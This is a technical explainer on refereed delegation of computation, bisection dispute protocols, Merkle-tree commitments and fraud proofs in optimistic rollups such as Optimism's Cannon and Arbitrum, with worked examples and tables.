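# Refereed delegation, fraud proofs and optimistic verification

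## Background on delegated computation, hash commitments and rollups

Refereed delegation lets a weak computer get the correct result of a long computation from powerful machines that it does not trust. The weak computer, acting as referee, gives the same task to two or more servers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, it checks one small piece of the disputed work to find out which server is wrong. The result is correct if at least one server computes correctly and follows the protocol, a condition known as the one-honest-server assumption.

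Optimistic verification applies the same idea to published results. Someone posts a result, and others treat it as correct unless someone demonstrates an error to the referee within a fixed period. That demonstration is called a fraud proof. Fraud proofs are used mainly in optimistic rollups, which run transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the data and results to it. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) puts the assets secured by rollups at more than $55 billion. This figure also includes rollups that attach a short cryptographic proof, called a validity proof, to each result. Researchers have also applied refereeing to neural-network computations, and AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has a similar structure.

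### The delegation problem

A client wants to know F(x), the output of a program F on an input x. The program takes T steps, more than the client can run, so another machine, the worker, runs it. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) requires that it be infeasible for the worker to make the client accept any value other than F(x). The client's effort must also stay far below T, or there would be no reason to delegate. In the scheme the paper sets out to improve, the worker's effort per input is polynomial in T, while the client's is polynomial only in the logarithm of T. If T is a billion, its base-2 logarithm is about 30.

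Schemes of this kind need only one server but must rely on cryptography, here fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) judged that no earlier solution was both general and practical. They instead delegated the computation to several servers and used the disagreements between them.

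If a client asks several servers and accepts the majority answer, an attacker who controls most of the servers can make it accept a wrong answer. Suppose that the correct answer is 28 and that the client asks three servers. Server A returns 28, but one attacker controls servers B and C, and both return 31, so the client accepts 31. Adding servers only raises the number that the attacker has to control, to three out of five or four out of seven. If three servers return three different answers, there is no majority to follow.

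The client could also accept unanimous answers and recompute F(x) itself whenever the servers disagree. This gives the right answer, but the client must run all T steps, which is the work it could not do itself. A single dishonest server can force the client to recompute every task by always returning a wrong answer.

*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) uses refereed delegation to outsource computations over large public logs such as the Bitcoin blockchain. It requires that the client learn the correct result even if all the servers but one are dishonest and collude. The client need not know which server is honest. Given servers A, B and C, the client compares A with B, finds the first step of the computation on which they differ, and checks that step. If B is wrong, the client discards B and repeats the process with A and C. An honest server wins each of its disputes because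 its version of the disputed step is correct. Each dispute eliminates a server, so n servers need at most n − 1 disputes, however many of the dishonest ones collude.

Refereed delegation assumes that at least one server is honest. Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that a client would not hire an operator it thought dishonest. The client worries that someone has broken into a server or coerced its operator, and this is less likely to happen to all the servers at once if they are independent. The assumption is reasonable for break-ins but weaker for mistakes that all the servers share.

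To compare two runs at some middle step, the client would have to compare two complete machine states, which may be gigabytes in size. It instead needs a short fingerprint of each state, one that a server cannot later match to a different state.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function H takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. A collision is a pair of different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y). Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs. H is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computation. For a good 256-bit function, the generic search takes about 2^128 evaluations. The formal definition uses a function picked at random from a family, because for any fixed function some short program prints a collision, even if nobody knows that program. Canetti and colleagues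 need nothing stronger than a collision-resistant family for their protocol.

A server that sends H(x) has committed itself to x. If it later presents a different y as the committed data, the client hashes y and sees that the result does not match. But this check requires the whole of y. A Merkle tree removes the difficulty by hashing the data in pairs, so that the client can check one item without the rest. Take a memory of eight cells with contents m0 to m7. Each leaf of the tree is the hash of one cell, and each node above is the hash of its two children joined together:

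```
                          r
              h0123               h4567
          h01       h23       h45       h67
         h0  h1    h2  h3    h4  h5    h6  h7
         m0  m1    m2  m3    m4  m5    m6  m7
```

The hash r at the top is the root. A client that holds only r asks for the content of cell 5. The server returns a value v together with three sibling hashes, h4, h67 and h0123. The client then computes, with ‖ for joining two strings:

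1. h5 = H(v)
2. h45 = H(h4 ‖ h5)
3. h4567 = H(h45 ‖ h67)
4. r′ = H(h0123 ‖ h4567)

It accepts v if r′ equals r. The cell's number, 101 in binary, determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, so the server cannot present another cell's content as that of cell 5.

The server can pass the check with a false value v for the cell only if there is a hash collision somewhere on the path. To see this, we compare the client's four computations with those in the true tree, starting from the top, where both produce r. If the inputs to that last hash differ, the server has found a collision. Otherwise, both computations agree on h4567, and the same reasoning applies one level down. If there is no collision higher up, then H(v) = H(m5) at the bottom although v differs from m5, which is also a collision.

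The number of siblings grows with the logarithm of the number of cells. A memory of about a billion cells needs 30 siblings, which take up 960 bytes with 256-bit hashes. The client can use the same siblings to compute the new root after a write. Once it has checked the old value of cell 5, it substitutes the new value and repeats the four computations, without seeing the other seven cells.

When the tree covers everything that determines how a machine will continue (its memory, registers and position in the program), the root is a state commitment. Two servers with the same state commitment at step k have the same state at step k, barring a hash collision. But a Merkle proof does not show that the root is correct, because a server can build a valid tree over false memory contents. Van den Hooff and colleagues point out that such data structures let a client outsource storage but not the computation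 on the data, so the client can use them only to check small steps.

### A smart contract as referee

In the original setting, the referee is the client, which wants the answer for its own use. In a rollup, thousands of people rely on the same result, and they need a referee that all of them trust.

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain without a central operator. The nodes agree on the order of transactions, and each node processes all of them to compute the current state. Ethereum is a blockchain whose transactions can also run programs, called smart contracts. Each contract is stored on the blockchain and has its own code, storage and balance of ether, Ethereum's currency. Nobody can make a contract depart from its code without the network's agreement, because the other nodes run the same code and reject any different result.

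A contract is trustworthy because many nodes repeat its computation, but this repetition also limits how much it can compute. Teutsch and Reitwießner's *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), which introduced the outsourcing system Truebit, notes that the machines then maintaining Bitcoin and Ethereum were arguably the most powerful computing resource in history, yet offered no more power for processing transactions than a typical smartphone. Adding nodes does not help, since each new node repeats the work of the others. Ethereum also deliberately keeps the work per node small so that anyone can run a node, according to Arbitrum's introduction to its own rollup.

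Ethereum rations this capacity with gas, a unit of computational work. Each instruction uses a certain amount of gas, and the sender of a transaction pays for the total at a price that rises with demand. Each block of transactions has a gas limit, so a computation that needs more gas than the limit cannot run in a single transaction, however much the sender is willing to pay. Chaliasos and colleagues report that Ethereum averages about 15 transactions a second, compared with more than 250 on rollups.

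A contract can therefore check a few hashes and re-execute one machine instruction, but not a day's worth of trading. It also runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so it cannot monitor for errors on its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that the network performs very small computations correctly and that attackers cannot subvert it. A rollup's guarantees depend on that assumption about the chain beneath it.

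### One batch and one withdrawal

An optimistic rollup keeps its own accounts and contracts and executes its own transactions. The rollup is called layer 2 (L2), and the base blockchain is called layer 1 (L1). To move ether onto the rollup, a user sends it to a bridge contract on Ethereum. The contract locks the ether, and the rollup credits the user with the same amount. The bridge contract therefore holds the funds that back every balance on the rollup, and it must pay them out only to the users who own them there.

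Suppose 500 users send transactions on OP Mainnet, the Optimism project's main rollup. The transactions go to the sequencer, the machine that orders them. *Background*, part of Optimism's technical specification, says that the project's software supports one active sequencer at a time and that this sequencer is not a trusted party. The sequencer executes the transactions, shows users the outcome almost at once, and posts the compressed batch to Ethereum, whose nodes store it without executing it. Much of the saving in fees comes from the 500 users sharing one posting cost.

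Once the batch is posted, the outcome is fixed because the program that updates the accounts is deterministic. Anyone with the earlier state and the batch can compute the one correct new state. The sequencer decides the order of transactions and can delay some of them, but it cannot choose the state that results from executing them in that order.

The contract on Ethereum does not have the new state, so a proposer executes the batch, computes the state commitment and posts it as a claim. In Optimism, a program called *op-proposer* does this job. Each claim it posts opens its own dispute procedure and stands unless someone challenges it successfully. A proposer also puts up money as a bond and forfeits it if the claim proves false.

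Validators re-execute the batch and compare their own state commitment with the proposer's. A validator that agrees need not act, as Arbitrum's *Assertion tree* explains for that rollup. If a validator disagrees, it posts a rival claim, and the contract referees the dispute by bisection, which repeatedly halves the disputed computation until a single step is left. Optimism calls validators "verifiers", and they may also act as proposers or challengers, while Arbitrum uses "validator" for anyone who posts or disputes a result. Ethereum's block-producing nodes are also called validators, but they do a different job.

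One of the 500 transactions is a withdrawal of 3 ether. Optimism's *Withdrawal flow* describes the route back to Ethereum, on which the user has to submit three transactions:

1. On the rollup, the user starts the withdrawal. A contract there hashes its details (among them the recipient, the amount and a number that prevents duplicates) and marks that hash in its storage as sent.
2. Once a proposer has posted a state commitment that covers the transaction, the user sends the bridge contract on Ethereum a Merkle proof that the mark is in the committed state.
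3. After the challenge window, seven days on the main network, the user sends a last transaction. The bridge contract checks that the proposer's claim has survived and pays out the 3 ether.

The contract could verify the Merkle proof in step 2 within seconds, but the wait is needed because the root may be false. A dishonest proposer could post a commitment to an invented state in which it has withdrawn all the ether in the bridge, and its Merkle proof against that root would be valid. Only a validator that has re-executed the batch can detect that the root is false, and the window gives it time to object.

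Withdrawals take a week because Ethereum, as the referee, cannot do the rollup's computation itself. Deposits and transactions within the rollup are not delayed. According to *Optimistic Rollups*, an explanatory page on ethereum.org, users who don't want to wait for a withdrawal can have a liquidity provider take it over and pay them on Ethereum immediately, for a fee. The provider can safely pay early because it can execute the chain itself and confirm that the withdrawal is valid.

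### Safety and liveness

A protocol of this kind is meant to provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that the referee never accepts a wrong result, and liveness means that it accepts a right result within a bounded time. A contract could guarantee safety alone by accepting no claims, or liveness alone by accepting every claim on arrival. A longer challenge window improves safety by giving an honest validator more time to act, but it also delays every correct withdrawal.

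Safety and liveness can fail separately. The contract accepts any claim that is not challenged in time, so safety is lost if a false claim is posted and no honest validator is watching, or if the validator's challenge arrives late. If an attacker disputes correct claims, nothing false goes through, but honest users have to wait. *Optimistic Rollups* says that a valid result will "eventually" win confirmation against such challenges. *Arbitrum Rollup Protocol*, an early design document, also promises safety and "eventual progress" given one honest participant with a bond. Eventual progress is weaker than liveness in the sense used here, because it sets no time limit. Arbitrum's current dispute protocol does set one. According to Arbitrum's glossary, the challenge window on its main chain, Arbitrum One, is 6.4 days, and a dispute adds at most one more period of the same length.

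"Liveness" has a narrower meaning in some of this literature. Optimism uses it to mean the ability of any party to get a transaction into the rollup within a bounded time. Chaliasos and colleagues use it in much the same way and reserve "finality" for irrevocable confirmation by a deadline. Optimism also lists availability, the ability of anyone to retrieve the computation's inputs, and treats it as part of validity. Safety depends directly on availability, since a validator without the batch cannot find or demonstrate an error.

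### Chronology

Nick Szabo introduced smart contracts in 1994. Canetti and colleagues presented their protocol at a conference in October 2011, and the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, appeared on 1 May 2013. *VerSum* followed in November 2014. Ethereum brought smart contracts into use in 2015, and Teutsch and Reitwießner's paper on Truebit is dated 16 November 2017. Arbitrum One launched in 2021, according to *Arbitrum One*, a profile of the chain by the data provider Token Terminal. By 31 August 2022, no public Arbitrum chain still ran the project's first software. In March 2024, Ethereum added blobs, a cheaper form of temporary storage where rollups now post their batches. Optimism opened its dispute procedure to any Ethereum account on 10 June 2024, according to *Fault proofs* by the security firm Hacken.

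## Finding the first step on which two servers disagree

Canetti and colleagues define refereed delegation so that the client gets a correct result if at least one server is honest, and does far less work than running the program. They also want an honest server to do little more than run the program once. The limit on the server's work matters as much as the limit on the client's. For example, in 2014 van den Hooff and colleagues still judged that producing cryptographic proofs of correctness gave servers too much overhead for a computation over the whole Bitcoin blockchain.

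If two servers run the same deterministic program from the same state but finish in different states, their states must match before some step and differ after it. The protocol has the client look for that step and execute it.

### The bisection algorithm

Suppose that both servers report a running time of T steps. The client proceeds as follows:

1. It fixes the program and the input, which together determine the starting state, and computes the state commitment for step 0.
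2. Each server runs the program and sends a commitment to its final state, the answer, and a Merkle proof that the final state contains this answer. If the two commitments match, the client accepts the answer.
3. If they differ, the client sets L = 0 and R = T.
4. While R − L is greater than 1, the client asks both servers for their state commitments after M steps, where M is the midpoint of L and R, rounded down. If the two match, M becomes the new L. If they differ, M becomes the new R.
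5. Once R = L + 1, the client asks one of the servers for a one-step proof. This contains the few parts of the state at L that the next instruction uses, with their Merkle siblings. The client checks them against the commitment at L, executes the instruction and computes the commitment that should follow.
6. It discards any server whose commitment at R differs from the one it has just computed.

Take a computation of 16 steps in which server A is honest and server B makes an error at step 11. B executes steps 12 to 16 correctly, but from a wrong state, and finishes with a wrong answer. The search takes four rounds:

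| Round | L | R | Midpoint | Commitments at the midpoint | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 | match | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | differ | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 | match | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 | differ | 10 to 11 |

The servers agree on the state after step 10 and disagree on the state after step 11. To keep the check small, this example uses a machine whose only changing state is the eight memory cells used earlier to explain Merkle trees, and the client knows the list of instructions. Step 11 adds 3 to cell 5, which holds 6. A has written 9 and B has written 8. The client asks for the old content of cell 5 and receives the value 6 with the three siblings h4, h67 and h0123. It computes four hashes to confirm that 6 belongs to the agreed state. It then replaces 6 with 9, computes four more hashes, and obtains A's commitment, so it rejects B's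 result. The client has received ten state commitments, totalling 320 bytes, and has executed one of the 16 steps. Real machines also have registers and a program counter, so the proof for one step is longer.

### Why the honest server wins

The proof uses the invariant that the servers' commitments agree at L and disagree at R throughout the search. This is true at the start because both servers begin from the client's commitment and their final commitments differ. Each round moves L to the midpoint if the commitments agree there and moves R to it otherwise, so the invariant still holds. Each round also shortens the interval between L and R, so the search must end with R = L + 1.

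Suppose A is honest. Then A's commitment at L is correct, and because B sent the same string, the client has a correct commitment without knowing which server to believe. A's commitment at R is also correct, so B's different commitment is wrong. If the client executes the instruction on the true contents of the state at L, it gets A's commitment at R.

The search only compares strings, so nothing so far requires the hash function to be collision-resistant. Collision resistance matters when the client accepts memory contents from a server it does not trust. If B supplies the one-step proof in the example, it could try to justify the 8 it wrote by claiming that cell 5 held 5, since 5 + 3 = 8. To do so, it would need a false Merkle proof that matches the agreed commitment, which requires a collision. The Merkle proof of the answer in step 2 prevents B from sending the correct final commitment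 with a false answer, in which case the client would see no disagreement to investigate.

The argument holds however B produces its commitments. B may have run a different program, or it may make up a new string for each question. Its state may even match A's again after an error. If B corrupts a cell at step 4 and an instruction overwrites that cell at step 7, the two states match again at step 8, so the search moves to later steps and finds another error at step 11. This is not B's first wrong step, but one wrong step is enough for the client to discard B.

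### Fewer rounds for more hashes

Halving a stretch of T steps until one is left takes ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds, which is 30 for a billion steps and 40 for a trillion. The client can save rounds by cutting the stretch into k parts instead of two. Each server then sends k − 1 commitments per round, and the client continues with a part whose ends satisfy the invariant. The search takes ⌈log_k T⌉ rounds, and each server sends (k − 1)⌈log_k T⌉ commitments. For 2^30 steps, slightly more than a billion, and 32-byte hashes, this gives:

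| Parts per round | Rounds | Commitments per server | Data per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 8 | 10 | 70 | 2.2 kB |
| 32 | 6 | 186 | 6 kB |
| 1,024 | 3 | 3,069 | 98 kB |
| 2^30 | 1 | about 1.07 billion | 34 GB |

Splitting the disputed steps into two parts each round requires the least data, and a client connected directly to its servers has little reason to use more parts, since a round takes a fraction of a second. On a blockchain, each round takes at least one transaction and some waiting. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling such disputes on Bitcoin, therefore does not prescribe the number of parts. The parties set a maximum number of rounds l when they set up the protocol, and with n parts per round the search can cover programs of up to n^l steps.

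The search also adds work for the servers, because they have to produce states from the middle of a run they have already finished. A server that kept no intermediate states has to rerun parts of the program. If it saves the state at L, it needs to execute only half of the remaining stretch to reach each new midpoint, and T/2 + T/4 + T/8 and so on adds up to less than T. A dispute therefore requires at most about one more run of the program from the server, plus the hashing. This overhead is modest for a single task, but van den Hooff and colleagues regard it as a drawback for a server with many clients, since a single dispute can take as long as the whole computation.

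### Unequal running times, silence and two dishonest servers

Servers may also disagree about how long the program runs. Suppose A reports 16 steps and B reports 20. Van den Hooff and colleagues limit the search to one step beyond the shorter run, here 17, because the two accounts must diverge by then. If A and B still agree after step 16, the client checks whether the program has ended in that state. If it has, B ran too long; otherwise, A stopped too early. Because the shorter claim sets the limit, a dishonest server cannot prolong the search against an honest one by exaggerating the running time. Two dishonest servers could both exaggerate it, so the client also refuses runs so long that the search would exceed 60 rounds.

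A server may stop answering when it is about to lose. The client in *VerSum* therefore counts silence as a loss, as it does malformed replies, oversized replies and invalid proofs. Without this rule, a dishonest server could block every dispute, but the rule means that the guarantee holds only if the honest server is reachable and quick. An attacker who can cut the honest server's connection, or feed it an input that makes its data structures very slow, can make it lose without forging anything. For this reason, van den Hooff and colleagues prove a bound on the honest server's response time before they prove that the client almost never discards that server.

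If both servers are lying, the client's own calculation in step 5 may match neither, in which case it discards both, or it may match one. Suppose B and C made the same error at step 3 of the computation, and C made another at step 11. The search may end at step 11, where B executed the instruction correctly from a state that was already wrong. The client then discards C and keeps B, although B's answer is false, so winning a dispute does not show that a server is honest. Each dispute does eliminate at least one server, because two different commitments at R cannot both be right, and it never eliminates a server that computed correctly and answered in time.

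### From two servers to many

Because of that property, the client can handle m servers by the successive eliminations described earlier. If eight servers give eight different answers for a computation of a billion steps, the client needs seven disputes of 30 rounds each, or 210 rounds if it runs them one after another. The client can instead pair the servers off as in a knockout tournament and run the disputes of each stage at the same time. There are still seven disputes, but the three stages take only 90 rounds. In general, van den Hooff and colleagues put the number of interactions at O(m log T) and the time at O(log m · log T).

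When a server loses a dispute, the client must eliminate only that server and not the answer it defended. Suppose that A is honest and that D, a dishonest server, gives the same correct answer as A. If the client picks D to defend this answer against B, D can send false commitments during the search and lose on purpose. If the client then discards the answer along with D, it rejects the correct result without ever hearing from A. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) rejects one tournament design because participants can lie during the search, and requires each answer to come with a Merkle root over the machine's states at every step. The referee can then check every commitment in the search against that root. This takes a lot of computation and storage, since participants must hash the state after every step and store a tree with one leaf per step.

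*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* builds on the framework of Canetti and colleagues, but replaces the client with a smart contract as referee. It gives protocols for two servers and for n servers, and proves them secure in the Universal Composability framework, meaning that they stay secure when other protocols run alongside them.

### Quin and VerSum

Canetti and colleagues first stated their protocol for Turing machines, a simple abstract model of computers, and then adapted it to the x86 processors in ordinary PCs. Their prototype, Quin, resolves disputes about Windows executables. It represents the running process's memory as a Merkle tree so that the client can check one processor instruction as described above. They ran Quin on commercial cloud servers with several parameter settings and concluded that the protocol was practical and efficient for both sides.

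Quin works with existing programs, in which any instruction may read or change any part of a shared global state. A small change in the input can therefore alter every later state, so the servers have to run the whole program again. This is a serious limitation if the input is a public log that grows every few minutes. Van den Hooff and colleagues built *VerSum* for that case. Instead of running existing programs, it requires purely functional ones, in which a function's result depends only on its arguments.

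In *VerSum*, the servers do not commit to machine states. They commit to a history of the function calls made and the values returned. Take the functions H(x) = x + 1, G(x) = 2·H(2x) and F(x) = G(x) + H(x), and let the client ask for F(5). The history has eight records:

| Record | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | F(5) starts |
| 2 | G(5) starts |
| 3 | H(10) starts |
| 4 | H(10) gives 11 |
| 5 | G(5) gives 22 |
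| 6 | H(5) starts |
| 7 | H(5) gives 6 |
| 8 | F(5) gives 28 |

Suppose that server B reports 31 because its record 5 contains 25 instead of 22. The client finds the longest initial part of the history on which the servers agree, here records 1 to 4, and then has to work out record 5 itself. It reads backwards from record 4, which closes the call H(10) and contains the number of records that call took up. The client can therefore skip over the call to record 2, the start of G(5), which is the innermost unfinished call. It runs G(5), taking the value 11 for H(10) from the agreed history, and obtains 22. It never runs H(10), which in a real program might take hours. The client repeats only the innermost function's own work, which is small if programmers keep their functions short.

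When the log grows, a server can copy the parts of the old history that have not changed. A function that processes a log first calls itself on the log without its newest entry, and the server already has the history of that call. This reuse depends on how programmers write the function. If a function that sums a list passes the running total as an argument, every call has new arguments and the server can reuse nothing. The server can reuse the old history if the function instead adds each entry to the total after the inner call returns.

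An ordinary Merkle tree is poorly suited to copying long stretches of history because it pairs neighbours by position, so one new record at the front changes every pair. Self-balancing trees are easy to join, but the same sequence can produce different trees and hence different roots. The client would then see a disagreement between two honest servers. Van den Hooff and colleagues designed SeqHash to avoid this. Each node's hash supplies a string of random-looking bits, and two neighbours merge when the left one has a 1 and the right one has a 0 in the same position. The content then determines the tree's shape, whatever order the server assembled the pieces in. A server that stores a correct history in a tree of the wrong shape counts as dishonest, because otherwise the search could end at a record on which both servers were right, leaving the client no basis for choosing between them.

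They tested the system on the Bitcoin blockchain as of January 2014, which held 14 GB of data and about 30 million transactions. A 123-line program computed which transaction outputs were unspent. The first run took 25 hours on one server and produced a history of 195 million records. With all arguments and return values, the history took up 365 GB, 26 times the size of the blockchain. After that, adding a block took 1.12 seconds on average, while Bitcoin produces one about every ten minutes.

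A dispute over 195 million records takes 28 rounds. Each reply in the search is a 32-byte hash, and the proof for the last record ranged from less than 10 KB to 600 KB. With the relevant data in memory, the server answered 87 search requests a second, and van den Hooff and colleagues estimated that a whole dispute would take under a second. When the server had to read from disk, it answered only nine requests a second, so 28 would take about three seconds. It answered ordinary queries about a single transaction much faster, at 4,000 a second from memory. Disputes should also be rare, since a client that has caught a server giving a wrong result can publish the evidence and warn others. The experiment therefore supports refereeing as a practical way to follow a growing log for programs rewritten in functional style, though it requires considerable storage.

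### Refereed games and protocols with one round

Hash-based bisection is secure only against servers with limited computing power, since a server with unlimited power could find collisions. Complexity theorists had already studied referees that face unlimited opponents. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1988), Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz described a weak verifier that consults an all-powerful oracle over lines on which an adversary tampers with messages. A fairness condition guarantees that some messages arrive intact, which plays the same role as the assumption that one server is honest. They showed that a polynomial-time verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it tosses coins in private.

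Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit that work with introducing refereed games. In such a game, one prover argues for a yes answer to a question and another argues for no. The prover who is right follows the protocol, and the other may do anything. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that with one round of private questions, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide exactly those in EXP, which are solvable in exponential time. The EXP result is plausible because bisection can search 2^n steps in only n rounds, but the proof cannot use hash commitments because these provers could break them.

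Algebra replaces the hashes. The prover's data, a string of bits, become the values of a polynomial at certain points. This polynomial, called the low-degree extension of the data, also has values at many other points. For instance, the bits 1, 0 are the values of 1 − t at t = 0 and t = 1, while the bits 1, 1 are the values of the constant polynomial 1. Modulo 101, these two polynomials agree only at t = 0, so a single randomly chosen point distinguishes them with probability 100/101. In the same way, a verifier can detect a change in one bit of a long string by checking one random point of its extension, and no amount of computing power helps a prover that cannot predict the point.

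*Refereed delegation of computation* uses these techniques to give a second protocol that needs only one round. It is statistically sound: the client accepts a wrong answer with only a small probability, even if the dishonest server has unlimited computing power. The one-round protocols then known for a single server all relied on limits to the server's power. The new protocol applies only to log-space uniform NC circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates in layers, and NC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with very few layers, which makes them easy to compute in parallel. Log-space uniform means that a machine with very little memory can generate the circuit's description, so the client need not read the whole description.

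Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round result and extended it to any number of rounds. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, meaning d layers, their r-round protocol exchanges d^(1/r) · polylog(s) bits, where polylog(s) is some power of log s. The client's work has the same bound if the circuit is log-space uniform and the client can look up one random point of the input's low-degree extension. The client can also compute that point itself, in time almost proportional to the input's length. The honest server's work is polynomial in s. For a depth of 4,096, the factor d^(1/r) is 4,096 with one round, 64 with two, 16 with three and 8 with four. The search with k parts follows the same pattern, since r rounds suffice for k^r steps. With one round, both bounds grow in proportion to the depth, so the protocol is useful for shallow circuits but not for a long sequential program.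 With about log d / log log s rounds, the communication falls to polylog(s) even for deep circuits. A protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum needs no honest second prover, but it takes d · polylog(s) rounds and as many bits of communication.

Assuming that one server is honest can save work even when there is no computation to bisect. In a protocol from *Refereed Learning* (2025), the verifier wants many answers from an oracle, which always gives the same reply to the same question, but the verifier can query it only once. It instead puts each question to two provers, one of whom is honest. As long as they agree, their answers are correct. The first time they disagree, the verifier asks the oracle that question to learn which prover lied, and then uses only the honest prover's answers.

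Multi-prover interactive proofs also date from 1988 and also have a weak verifier questioning several powerful provers, but they assume instead that the provers cannot communicate once the questioning begins. All the provers may be dishonest, and they may agree on a strategy beforehand. The verifier questions them separately and looks for contradictions that they could have avoided only by communicating. With two provers, it can check any claim in nondeterministic exponential time, a class that contains EXP.

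If two dishonest servers both report 31 when the answer is 28, a refereed client sees no disagreement and accepts 31. A multi-prover verifier would very probably catch them if they were isolated from each other, but a client that rents servers over the internet cannot enforce that isolation. Bisection does not require isolation, because one honest server that answers in time wins even if the dishonest servers share everything they know, including the client's questions.

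## Checking a single machine step

The search leaves the referee with a single step to check. To check it, the referee needs the agreed state commitment, the one-step proof, the instruction, and a rule that gives exactly one next state. In the earlier eight-cell example, the check involved only one cell and an addition, but a rollup has to apply the same check to a program that processes whole blocks of transactions.

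### One load instruction in Cannon

Cannon, the machine Optimism uses in its disputes, has two versions. One is an emulator, a program that imitates a MIPS processor on the server's own computer. The other is a contract, *MIPS64.sol*, that executes a single MIPS instruction on Ethereum. The machine's memory is a Merkle tree with 32-byte leaves and 59 levels, which covers all 2^64 bytes that a 64-bit processor can address.

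Loading a word from memory and adding it to a register takes two MIPS instructions, and therefore two steps. Suppose that the servers disagree about the load, which copies the 8-byte word at the address in register 4 plus 16 into register 8. Register 4 holds 4,096, and the instruction itself is stored at address 65,536. Following Optimism's description of the contract, the check proceeds as follows:

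1. A server submits the machine's global state, 188 bytes that include the memory root and a step counter. The referee hashes them and compares the result with the agreed commitment.
2. The server submits the state of the active thread, 298 bytes with the program counter and 32 registers, and a 32-byte hash that covers the threads below it on a stack. The referee checks both against the stack's hash in the global state.
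3. The first memory proof contains the leaf at address 65,536 and its 59 siblings. The referee computes the root, compares it with the memory root and reads the instruction.
4. The address to load from is 4,096 + 16 = 4,112. A second memory proof opens the leaf for addresses 4,096 to 4,127, and the referee reads the eight bytes that start at 4,112. They contain the number 6.
5. The referee writes 6 into register 8, advances the program counter and adds 1 to the step counter.
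6. It hashes the new thread state, updates the stack's hash and hashes the new global state. This gives the one correct commitment for the next state.

The server has submitted about 4.4 kB of data. The next step adds register 8 to register 9. Both registers are in the thread state, so this step needs only the memory proof for the instruction. If register 8 holds 6 and register 9 holds 3, register 9 will hold 9 after the step.

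Neither step changes the memory root, but an instruction that stores a word does. The referee computes the new root from the leaf's siblings, as in the eight-cell example. The function that does this does not check the siblings, so the contract must first confirm that they produce the old root when combined with the old leaf. Otherwise, a server could supply false siblings and change the rest of the memory as well as the one word.

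### Making every run identical

Two honest servers must have the same state after every step. Otherwise the search could end at a step on which they differ although neither has made an error. Ordinary programs do not meet this condition. They read the clock, for example, or use threads that the operating system schedules differently on each run. The specification of Cannon published by Base, another rollup, replaces each source of variation with a fixed rule:

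| Source of variation | Rule in Cannon |
|---|---|
| Clock | The time is the step counter divided by 10 million, in seconds |
| Random numbers | A fixed formula computes them from the step counter |
| Threads | One thread runs at a time, in a fixed order, for at most 100,000 steps before a switch |
| Unused memory | Every cell contains zero |
| Files and keyboard | Opening a file fails, and the standard input is always empty |

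At step 25,000,000, the clock therefore shows 2.5 seconds on every server, whatever the actual time. A forced switch between threads uses a step without executing an instruction, and the contract has to apply this rule too. Optimism and Arbitrum also remove floating-point arithmetic, which can give different results on different processors (Ye, Misra and colleagues, *Specular*, 2022).

Programs normally ask an operating system for services such as memory or a new thread. Cannon has no operating system, so it imitates a small part of Linux. The first version of the contract returned zero for any request it did not recognise, but the current version stops with an error so that unexpected behaviour cannot go unnoticed.

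### Reading chain data by its hash

The program still needs outside data, mainly the batches on Ethereum and the rollup's earlier state. If each server could choose this data, a dishonest one could supply invented transactions. Cannon therefore lets the program request data only by its hash. Data with the hash h is a preimage of h, and the mechanism that returns it is called a preimage oracle. Every server gets the same answer, because two different answers would be a hash collision.

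The program starts from a few hashes that the dispute fixes, such as an Ethereum block hash. It requests the block header with this hash, finds the root of the transaction tree in it, and requests the nodes of that tree until it reaches the batch. A companion program on the server's computer, *kona-host*, fetches the data. Cannon reads at most eight bytes per step, so a 500-byte header takes at least 63 reads.

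If the disputed step is one of these reads, a server posts the data to another contract, *PreimageOracle.sol*, and the referee takes the bytes from there. For any other step, the referee does not need the oracle, because anything the program has already read is in its memory, which the memory root covers.

A preimage oracle works only if an honest server can obtain the data and submit it. In Arbitrum's design, the one-step proof for a read must contain the whole preimage, so the preimage must fit in one Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum's *One Step Proof Assumptions* sets the limit at 117,964 bytes, which is 90% of the largest transaction that Geth, a widely used Ethereum client, accepts. The contract cannot detect a request for data that is too long or that nobody has, so Arbitrum relies on its program never making one. The program requests only recent block headers and pieces of the rollup's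 state, which are small and which validators keep.

### Four choices of machine

Optimism now runs *kona-client* in Cannon, a program which derives the rollup's state from the posted data. It is written in Rust and compiled into MIPS instructions. A single operation in a user's contract can take many MIPS instructions, so the runs are long. If a block took 3 billion instructions, bisection would find the disputed one in 32 rounds.

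Arbitrum compiles the same Go source code in two ways. For everyday use, it compiles the source to fast code for the validator's processor. For disputes, it compiles the source to WebAssembly, a portable machine code, and then converts this to a modified version called WAVM, which its contract can check one instruction at a time.

The Cartesi Machine is a complete computer with a RISC-V processor. It runs Linux so that developers can use ordinary languages and tools. A contract that implemented the whole computer would be large, so Cartesi's contract implements a simpler RISC-V processor, the microarchitecture, which runs an emulator of the full machine. According to Cartesi, the contract executes exactly one instruction of this simpler processor. This design keeps the contract small, but it turns each instruction of the full machine into many steps.

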